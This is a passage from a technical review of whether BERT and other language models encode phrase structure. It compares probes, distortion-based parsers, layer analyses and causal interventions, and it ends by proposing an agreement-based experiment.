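| Two thirds replaced / two thirds replaced | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |
| Two thirds replaced / normal | 78.3 | 74.6 | 48.0 |

BERT's score falls by 10.8 points when two thirds of the words change, but the control's score also falls, so BERT's lead shrinks only from 29.1 to 24.9 points. Most of that lead therefore does not depend on the sentences making sense. The last row supports this, since a probe trained on nonsense still works fairly well on normal text.

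The drop may even overstate the role of meaning, because some replacements produced bad grammar, such as "did rejected". Arps and colleagues note that this could account for part of the drop.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in a collection of web text with plausible English non-words, to which they added regular endings. They trained two probes for dependency trees on normal sentences and tested them on the altered ones.

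One probe predicts which words are linked. Its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, although BERT remained 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word and its position. The other probe predicts how far apart two words are in the tree. BERT's lead over a rule that always gives the most common tree for a sentence's length fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037 in rank correlation. RoBERTa's lead fell by 77%, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to the next.

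Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes rely partly on meaning, but they draw no conclusion about BERT's knowledge of syntax. A probe trained only on normal sentences may fail on invented words even if the vectors still contain the syntactic information. Invented words are also new to the model, whereas Arps and colleagues used words whose grammar it had already learned. Both differences would make the invented-word test harder. The results therefore do not contradict each other, and the retrained probes are better evidence about what the model represents.

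*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) ran controlled tests on probes trained on BERT-large, Mistral 7B and Llama-2 7B. A word's predictability had little effect on accuracy. The distance between words and the depth of nesting mattered far more. The probes tended to link nearby words, and they did poorly on deeply nested structures. In simple sentences, separating a subject from its verb by three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. These probes recover dependency links, but a constituency parser with a similar preference for nearby words could find short phrases and miss long ones.

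The nonsense test is easy to adapt to distortion scores. Arps and colleagues' procedure might turn "they watched a film this afternoon" into "they melted a treaty this century", which has the same tree. If distortion measures structure, "a treaty" should still move less than "melted a". A full test would have four steps:

1. Make two altered versions of the Penn Treebank test set, with one third and two thirds of the words replaced, and discard sentences that are no longer grammatical.
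2. Keep the layer that worked best on the normal development sentences.
3. Parse all three versions and compare their S-F1 and their recall for each type of phrase.
4. Repeat the procedure with random weights.

The parser avoids Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's main difficulty because it has no trained component that could have learned to rely on normal sentences. Strange words may increase distortion generally, but length normalization cancels any increase that affects all spans of the same length equally. Without useful information, the distortion parser should fall to about 18, the level of random or balanced trees. The floor for this test is therefore that level rather than the right-branching score of 40, which would be the same on every version because the gold trees do not change.

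A large drop would be harder to interpret than a small one, because nonsense sentences lack both meaning and the usual associations between words. Comparing phrases and non-phrases whose words occur together equally often would help separate these two effects. Li and Lu report neither test.

### When the treebank and the model disagree

The gold trees can also make a score misleading. In the example sentence, S-F1 penalizes "watched a film" and "watched a" equally, although the first fits inside the gold verb phrase and the second crosses the gold phrase "a film". Counting the predicted spans that cross a gold phrase would distinguish spans that conflict with the gold tree from spans that only add detail to it, but Li and Lu do not report this count.

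A lead over right-branching trees is more impressive when the evaluator has removed punctuation. If "they watched a film this afternoon" keeps its full stop, every non-trivial span of the right-branching tree includes the stop and none of the gold phrases do, so the tree's F1 is 0 instead of 0.57. Kim and colleagues suggest that removing punctuation gave right-branching trees an unexpected advantage on MNLI. It also takes away marks that the language model saw throughout its training.

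Wu and colleagues never showed BERT a treebank, so they see no reason why its "natural" syntax should match one. They argue that a low score does not mean that syntax is absent, and that their result is only a lower bound on what BERT can do. Shi and colleagues similarly note that unsupervised parsers may produce good trees that break a treebank's conventions.

Conventions make a large difference. Arps and colleagues compared constituency trees with dependency trees for the same sentences. 97% of the groupings in the dependency trees also appear in the constituency trees, but only 54% of the groupings in the constituency trees appear in the dependency trees. A method that recovered every dependency grouping perfectly would therefore have an F1 of about 69 against the constituency trees.

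The argument that a model's trees reflect a different syntax is hard to test if any disagreement with the treebank can count as evidence for it. It becomes testable when it predicts something besides the treebank score. One of two such tests from Wu and colleagues uses scoring that is more tolerant of different conventions. In BERT's tree for "It closed on Sunday", the main word of "on Sunday" is "on", while in the gold tree it is "Sunday". Another annotation scheme also makes "on" the main word. Under strict scoring, BERT's dependency trees beat a baseline that links neighbouring words by 6.7 points. The lead grows to 12.2 points when the direction of a link does not matter, and to 28.4 under a measure designed to ignore such differences in convention. Some of the apparent errors are therefore differences in convention.

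The other test uses the trees in a practical task, judging a review's sentiment toward one feature of a laptop or restaurant. The classifier gives more weight to words close to that feature in a dependency tree.

| Source of distances | Accuracy, laptops | Accuracy, restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Word position only | 75.2 | 81.1 |
| Trees from a supervised parser | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| Trees from BERT | 76.0 | 81.2 |
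| Trees that link each word to its neighbour | 74.4 | 80.8 |

BERT's trees do as well as the supervised parser's, but trees that ignore the words score only 0.4 to 1.6 points lower. The task barely distinguishes good trees from bad ones, so it provides little evidence that BERT's trees capture a useful alternative syntax. It also provides no direct evidence about constituency trees.

Agreement between models would be better evidence. If BERT and its relatives shared a syntax that differed from the treebank's, their trees should resemble one another more than they resemble the gold trees. Shayegh and colleagues compared parsers trained on raw text and did not find this pattern. The trees from Arps and colleagues' probes match one another about as well as they match the treebank, with F1 scores of 80 to 83 on normal sentences. However, those probes were trained on gold trees, so they were unlikely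 to reveal a different syntax. Comparing trees extracted from several frozen models would be a fairer test.

The three perturbations allow another test within a single model. A researcher could build trees using substitution and decontextualization, pick out the spans that conflict with the gold tree, and measure how much moving those spans changes the vectors. If the spans are real units for the model rather than errors, moving them should distort the vectors less than moving the gold phrases of the same length that they replaced. Passing the test would show that the model consistently treats the spans as units, but this could still be because their meaning is self-contained.

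### A checklist for reported results

- Compare the score with random, balanced, left-branching and right-branching trees on the same sentences, using the same treatment of punctuation and trivial spans.
- Run the parsing rule on random numbers, and test it in a language where right-branching trees score poorly.
- Repeat the extraction with random weights, choosing the layer or head in the same way as for the trained model.
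- Count every setting that the researchers chose with gold trees, and find out how well a supervised parser does when it trains on those trees.
- Look at recall by phrase type and length, because a good average can hide missing verb phrases.
- Test the method on grammatical nonsense, and compare the drop with that of a random-weight control.
- If the researchers attribute low scores to a different syntax, look for a prediction that could have failed.

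## What the best layer shows about where syntax is encoded

The distortion parser builds its best trees from layer 10 of BERT-base, so it is tempting to conclude that BERT keeps its syntax there. That conclusion combines three separate claims:

- The vectors at layer 10 contain information about phrase structure.
- Distortion recovers more phrase structure from layer 10 than from any other layer.
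- BERT relies on the phrase structure in layer 10 when it predicts words.

Comparing layers supports only the claim about distortion. Layer 10 must contain some information about phrases, since its trees beat the simple baselines. Layer 6's lower score does not mean that it contains less, because distortion may be worse at detecting the information there. The comparison also does not use BERT's predictions, so it cannot show what they depend on.

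### The best layer changes with the readout

A readout is any procedure that turns a model's internal values into a tree. Three readouts of the same frozen BERT-base model work best at different layers: syntactic distance at layer 9, distortion at layer 10 and MART at layer 12.

Kim and colleagues' trained probe shows how much a stronger readout can change the picture. They trained it separately on each of the 12 layers of XLNet-base. The table gives the best and worst layers, with recall in percent:

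| Readout | Layer | S-F1 | Noun phrase | Verb phrase | Subordinate clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe, best layer | 7 | 65.1 | 82 | 67 | 61 |
| Trained probe, worst layer | 1 | 58.0 | 75 | 56 | 47 |
| Trained probe, random weights | – | 41.2 | 58 | 29 | 28 |
| Training-free attention distances | 9 | 40.1 | 56 | 26 | 35 |

Layer 1, the worst layer, scores 16.8 points above the network with random weights, and the best layer scores 7.1 points above layer 1. About 70% of the gain from pretraining is therefore already present at layer 1. Some of this gain probably comes from the individual words, because a pretrained model's input vectors carry information about parts of speech. A control by Arps and colleagues that kept only BERT's trained input vectors also recovered some phrase structure.

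The probe also finds 67% of verb phrases, compared with 26% for the training-free method on the same model. Training the probe cannot explain most of this difference, because the probe finds only 29% when the model's weights are random. Low recall for verb phrases in extracted trees is therefore weak evidence that the vectors lack information about these phrases.

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, found even smaller differences between layers. They trained RoBERTa-type models on sentences generated by a probabilistic grammar of English. They trained probes on Penn Treebank sentences to predict, for each word, whether the smallest phrase containing it and the next word lies deeper in the tree than the smallest phrase containing it and the previous word. In their 12-layer model, a linear probe was right 60.6% of the time on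 the input vectors and 76.0% at layer 1. From layer 4 to layer 12, accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 80.3%.

The best layer depended on how Zhao and colleagues scored the probe. Accuracy was highest at layers 5 to 7. But a probe can succeed by memorizing words, so they also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict those labels instead. The difference between the two accuracies, called selectivity, was greatest at layer 9. The differences between layers were small, so neither result identifies a special layer for syntax.

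### Why distortion can peak later than a probe

A probe learns which dimensions of a vector to use, while distortion adds up the changes in all of them. Suppose one dimension moves by 1 when a perturbation keeps a phrase whole and by 2 when it breaks the phrase, adding 1 or 4 to the squared distance. If the other dimensions add from 0 to 50 in a middle layer, distortion will hardly distinguish phrases from non-phrases. If they add only 0 to 2 in a later layer, every broken phrase will have a higher distortion than every intact one. A probe could give all its weight to the useful dimension and do equally well at both layers.

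The way a masked model processes words gives another reason. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) measured how much information a word's vector holds about which word it is. In a masked model, this information declined through most of the layers and then recovered in the top two. The paper calls the first phase context encoding and the second token reconstruction, and suggests that the recovered information comes from the surrounding words.

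Distortion depends on how strongly a word's vector reflects its context, so it could keep improving from layer to layer until the model stops encoding context. A probe may need only enough context to locate nearby phrase boundaries, which much earlier layers could provide. This explanation fits BERT-base, where distortion works best at layer 10, just below the top two layers. It fits RoBERTa-base less well, where the best layer is 11 of 12.

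Distortion does not always peak at a later layer than probes do. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained their dependency probes on layer 16 of BERT-large because earlier work had found dependency structure easiest to recover there. In the same model, distortion works best at layer 15. The evidence that distortion peaks later also comes mostly from comparing different models. A better comparison would run both readouts on every layer of one model, using the same sentences and the same tree score.

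### Where other studies find syntax

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in Transformer language models. Of these, 56 used probes and reported which layers the probes worked best on, most often the middle ones. Graichen and colleagues note that these studies usually describe syntactic information as stronger in the middle layers but not exclusive to them. The boundary between "middle" and "upper" also varies from study to study.

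Of the 147 probing studies with outcomes recorded in the review, 85% recovered syntactic information. Some of this agreement may reflect a tendency to publish positive results. The evidence is also less varied than the number of articles suggests, since BERT and its variants account for 58% of all results in the review and 91% of the articles include English.

Reporting only the best layer can also hide differences between small and large structures. *Derivational Probing* (2025) traced which layers of BERT represent each part of a dependency tree. In "the concert caused a major stir", the small structures are the links inside phrases, such as "the" to "concert" and "major" to "stir". The large structure is made up of the links from the main verb, "caused", to "concert" and "stir".

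At each layer ℓ, the researchers combined a word's vectors from the input up to that layer in a weighted average. They trained a probe to make the distances between these averaged vectors match the distances between words in the dependency tree, built a tree from them, and measured the share of links it got right, S(ℓ). They then computed the expected layer:

E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ − 1)), summed over all layers ℓ

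The expected layer is the average layer at which accuracy improves, weighted by the size of each improvement. If accuracy on the small structures rises by 30 points at layer 1 and 10 points at layer 2, their expected layer is (1 × 30 + 2 × 10) / 40 = 1.25. If accuracy on the large structure rises by 10 points at layer 2, 10 at layer 4 and 20 at layer 6, its expected layer is 4.5.

The researchers applied this to 50,000 single-clause Wikipedia sentences, using trees from an automatic parser as the reference. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the large structure had a higher expected layer than the small ones in all four sentence types. BERT therefore appears to represent small phrases first and then connect them. GPT-2 did not show this order, and its expected layers for small and large structures were close together.

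This order might be partly an artifact of the probe. Links to the main verb tend to be longer than links inside a phrase, and Diego-Simón and colleagues found that such probes are less accurate for words that are far apart. The method also works only with dependency trees, so it cannot show when BERT represents a whole verb phrase as a unit. Still, if large phrases emerge in later layers than small ones, a readout that must recover both could work best at a higher layer than one that mainly recovers small phrases.

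*Derivational Probing* also compared sentences in which BERT chose the right verb form ("the senators behind the architect avoid") with those in which it chose the wrong one ("avoids"). The large structure tended to appear too early when BERT-base made a mistake and too late when BERT-large did. The researchers suggest that there is a best time to connect the phrases. The evidence is weak because the two models failed on only 16 and 17 of 1,000 sentences, and the patterns go in opposite directions.

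### Whether probe accuracy predicts grammatical behaviour

If models use the structure that probes recover, we might expect models with more accurate probes to make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian et al., 2025) tested this in 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, including both sizes of RoBERTa but not BERT.

Agarwal and colleagues trained three kinds of dependency probe on each model and checked whether the probes' accuracy predicted the model's score on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "many girls insulted themselves" and "many girls insulted herself". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

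None of the three types of probe had a statistically significant relationship with the models' overall BLiMP scores, and the most widely used type explained about 5% of the variation between models. Of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, only agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and their antecedents showed a significant relationship. This may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted one area, irregular word forms.

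They then looked at individual links that should matter, such as the one between a subject and its verb. They counted a match when the probe found the link and the model passed the pair, or when the probe missed the link and the model failed. For most models, on three of four difficult test sets, the results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases, which is close to what unrelated results would give. If the probe and the model are each right 70% of the time independently, they will match in 58% of cases.

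These results show that a probe score is a poor guide to grammatical ability, but they do not show that models ignore syntactic structure. With only 32 models, a moderate relationship would be hard to detect, and differences in training could hide one. A model could also use syntactic information in a form that a linear probe does not recover. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter the models' vectors, so they could not directly test whether the models use the information that the probe finds.

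### When a model encodes something but answers wrongly

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) compared what models encode with how they answer, using the same sentences for both. Mary would be the one to leave in "John told Mary to leave", but John would be in "John promised Mary to leave". The sentences differ only in the main verb, and choosing the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer only with "told".

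They tested seven models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-4 families on 48 such sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. Each sentence required a choice between the two people. They measured this choice by comparing the probabilities the model gave the two answers, applying the model's own output step to the vectors of earlier layers, and training a linear probe on those vectors.

In every model, the answers had the lowest average accuracy, and the probe did at least as well as the output step. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, had the largest gap. When asked who would leave in sentences like the one with "promised", it answered correctly 25.0% of the time, while the output step reached 66.7% and the probe 90.3%.

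The comparison favours the probe, because Lu and colleagues report its accuracy at the best layer and for the best combination of words. The output step also gets its best layer, while the model gets only one chance to answer. More importantly, the size of the gap depends on how they ask the question. The table gives accuracy on the sentences like the one with "promised", in percent:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | Qwen3-14B Instruct |
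|---|---|---|
| Model answers a question | 25.0 | 79.2 |
| Model chooses a paraphrase | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Model chooses an answer, averaged over both orders | 50.0 | 93.8 |
| Model chooses a label, averaged over both orders | 64.6 | 95.8 |
| Probe, best layer | 90.3 | 100.0 |

Lu and colleagues say the gap persists in the larger model, but that model comes within about 6 points of the probe in the two tests that average over option order. Much of the apparent failure to use the information may therefore come from the question format.

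The small model has a different problem, which is that its probe may have learned that "promise" goes with the first person without detecting any structure in the sentence. When Lu and colleagues tested the probes on verbs not seen in training, accuracy fell by at least 30 points in all six models other than Qwen3-14B Instruct, where the standard version of the probe fell only from 95.8% to 94.4%. The clearest evidence that a model encodes the relation thus comes from Qwen3-14B Instruct, which can also answer correctly in a suitable format.

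Their experiments on the models' internal vectors are more relevant to the best-layer question. They copied vectors from a sentence the model had answered correctly into one it had answered wrongly, one layer at a time, and measured how often this fixed the answer. To isolate the effect of a correct source, they subtracted how often copying from another wrongly answered sentence also fixed it.

| Model | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for copying | Net gain in corrected answers |
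|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 7 | 9 | 24 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B base | 18 | 18 to 20 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 16 | 26 | 37 points |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 17 | 27 | 19 points |

In the two models trained to follow instructions, copying worked best ten layers above the probe's best layer. Lu and colleagues also shifted the vectors of Qwen3-0.6B Instruct along the direction its probe had learned, at a range of strengths, but none of the target answers changed. The samples are small, but the results show that the layer where a probe works best need not be the layer where a change affects the output most.

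### Interventions on syntax

Unlike a probe, an intervention can test whether a model uses the syntactic information it encodes, because researchers change the model's internal values and measure the effect on its output. Graichen and colleagues found that only 19% of the studies they reviewed included interventions.

Recent interventions on syntax have had mixed results. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) examined attention heads that link verbs to their subjects. Even when these heads were forced to attend to a different noun, the models' predictions still fitted the real subject better. A head can therefore track a grammatical relation closely without being essential to the prediction.

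Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, found clearer evidence that models use syntax. They studied sentences such as "I know what he looked down and saw", in which "what" is the object of a verb in one of two joined verb phrases. By changing selected parts of the models' vectors, they showed that the models process these sentences with the same mechanism as ordinary "what" questions. In less acceptable sentences, such as "I know what he hates art and loves", that mechanism is partly blocked. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the effects of changing vectors in GPT-OSS, a left-to-right model, depended at least partly on sentence structure, not only on word order.

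*Amnesic Probing* (2020), the closest test for BERT, removed information about where phrases start and end from one layer at a time, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. When the word to be predicted was masked, removing information about phrase starts hurt prediction most at layers 5 and 7, and removing information about phrase ends hurt it most at layer 6. These layers are well below layer 10, where distortion works best.

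When the word was visible, removing linguistic information sometimes improved prediction, and the most important layers changed. The layers where BERT uses phrase boundaries may therefore depend on the input as well as on the model. This matters for the distortion parser because it compares the vectors of visible words.

The removal method may also do too much damage. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared INLP, an older method that repeatedly removes whatever a linear classifier can use, with two more precise methods. In one test with masked words, BERT scored 57.0 with nothing removed. Removing random directions lowered the score to 9.2 with INLP but left it at 56.5 or higher with the newer methods. When the newer methods removed the targeted information, the score fell to 44.6 and 48.2, so BERT's predictions do depend on some linguistic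 information. However, the layers that *Amnesic Probing* identified for phrase boundaries need to be confirmed with a gentler method.

### Why predicting a masked word could involve parsing

Zhao and colleagues showed how masked-word training could reward a model for computing something like a parse, even though phrases aren't part of the training objective. Their argument applies to text generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar. To predict a hidden word in such text as accurately as possible, a model has to take into account every tree that could have produced the visible words.

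The Inside-Outside algorithm does this without listing the trees. For each span and each phrase category A, it computes two probabilities. The inside probability α(A, i, j) is the chance that A expands into exactly the words from i to j. The outside probability β(A, i, j) is the chance of generating the rest of the sentence with A in the place of that span. Multiplying them and dividing by the probability of the sentence gives the chance that the span is a phrase of type A. If word i is hidden, the probability that it is w is proportional to

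Σ β(A, i, i) · Pr(A → w), summed over all categories A

Pr(A → w) is the probability that category A produces the word w. In "they watched a ___ this afternoon", the outside probabilities measure how well a noun, a verb or another type of word would fit the gap. Computing them requires the inside probabilities of the surrounding spans, so the best possible prediction of the missing word uses the same quantities as a parser.

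Zhao and colleagues proved that a Transformer could carry out the algorithm, but an exact version for the Penn Treebank grammar would need about 1,600 attention heads per layer. They reduced this to 15 by keeping only common categories and combining related ones. The smaller version has an S-F1 of 71.3, compared with 78.8 for the exact algorithm. It still needs about 50 layers for a 25-word sentence, compared with the 12 in BERT-base, because each layer handles spans of only one length.

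The models that they trained on artificial text probably use a different method. The table compares models with 12 attention heads per layer on Penn Treebank sentences. It gives the S-F1 of trees from a linear probe, and the correlation between the algorithm's span probabilities and those predicted by a small neural network trained on the last layer:

| Layers | S-F1 | Correlation, two-word spans | Correlation, ten-word spans |
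|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 68.1 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 69.3 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

A three-layer model cannot process ten-word spans by adding one word per layer, yet probes can predict the probabilities of these spans almost as well from its vectors as from those of a 12-layer model. The correlation for ten-word spans also depends heavily on the type of probe, falling from 0.77 to 0.51 in the 12-layer model when the probe is linear. These results show that the models encode information related to span probabilities, but not that they run the Inside-Outside algorithm.

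The proof identifies the best predictions, but any computation that produces them would do equally well. Real sentences also do not come from a context-free grammar, and BERT can often predict a word from meaning or common word combinations. The proof makes it plausible that masked models develop information about phrases, but it does not establish that BERT parses.

### Is a masked language model an implicit parser?

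Li and Lu call masked language models "implicit parsers" in the title of their paper. That is reasonable if it means that a model contains enough information for another program to build a partly correct tree. Their parser recovers many phrases without training on trees, and phrase-sensitive distortion appears only after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues explain why masked-word training could produce this information, and they show that it can develop in models trained on artificial text without ordinary meaning.

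Li and Lu's results do not show that BERT is a parser in the stronger sense, in which it determines which words belong together and its later steps rely on the result. Their chart parser ensures that the selected phrases fit into one tree, and BERT might hold many partial clues without ever producing a single structure. The trees also miss many phrases, although probes suggest that the readout may be partly responsible. Most importantly, Li and Lu never tested whether BERT's predictions depend on the groupings they recovered.

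A suitable test needs a prediction that changes with the grouping of the words. For example:

- "Both the owner of the dog and the cat ___ here" requires "are", because the owner and the cat are both here.
- "The owner of both the dog and the cat ___ here" requires "is", because only the owner is here.

The sentences contain the same words, but "the dog and the cat" is a phrase only in the one that requires "is". If BERT uses phrase structure, changing its internal grouping should change the verb it predicts. An experiment could work as follows:

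1. Collect many such pairs and keep those for which BERT predicts both verbs correctly.
2. Find the directions in the vectors that distinguish the two groupings, using sentences such as "she saw both the owner of the dog and the cat". The grouping there does not affect the form of the verb, so the directions are less likely to represent singular and plural.
3. In the original pairs, exchange the values along those directions for the words "the dog and the cat", leaving the masked position alone. Check whether BERT switches between "is" and "are".
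4. Repeat this at every layer, and compare the results with exchanges along random directions and between sentences with the same grouping.

Distributed Alignment Search could make the test more sensitive. As *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) explains, this method rotates the vector space to find a direction that changes the output in a chosen way. But a search for directions that turn "is" into "are" might find only the distinction between singular and plural, so the researcher would have to test the directions on other constructions where the same grouping affects a different prediction.

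If the exchange changes the verb mainly around layer 10, BERT uses phrase structure near the layer where distortion recovers it best. If it does so mainly at layers 5 to 7, BERT uses phrase structure before that layer. If the exchange changes the verb at no layer, the recovered groupings may be a by-product of other processing, though BERT could store the relevant information in a form that the exchange does not capture.
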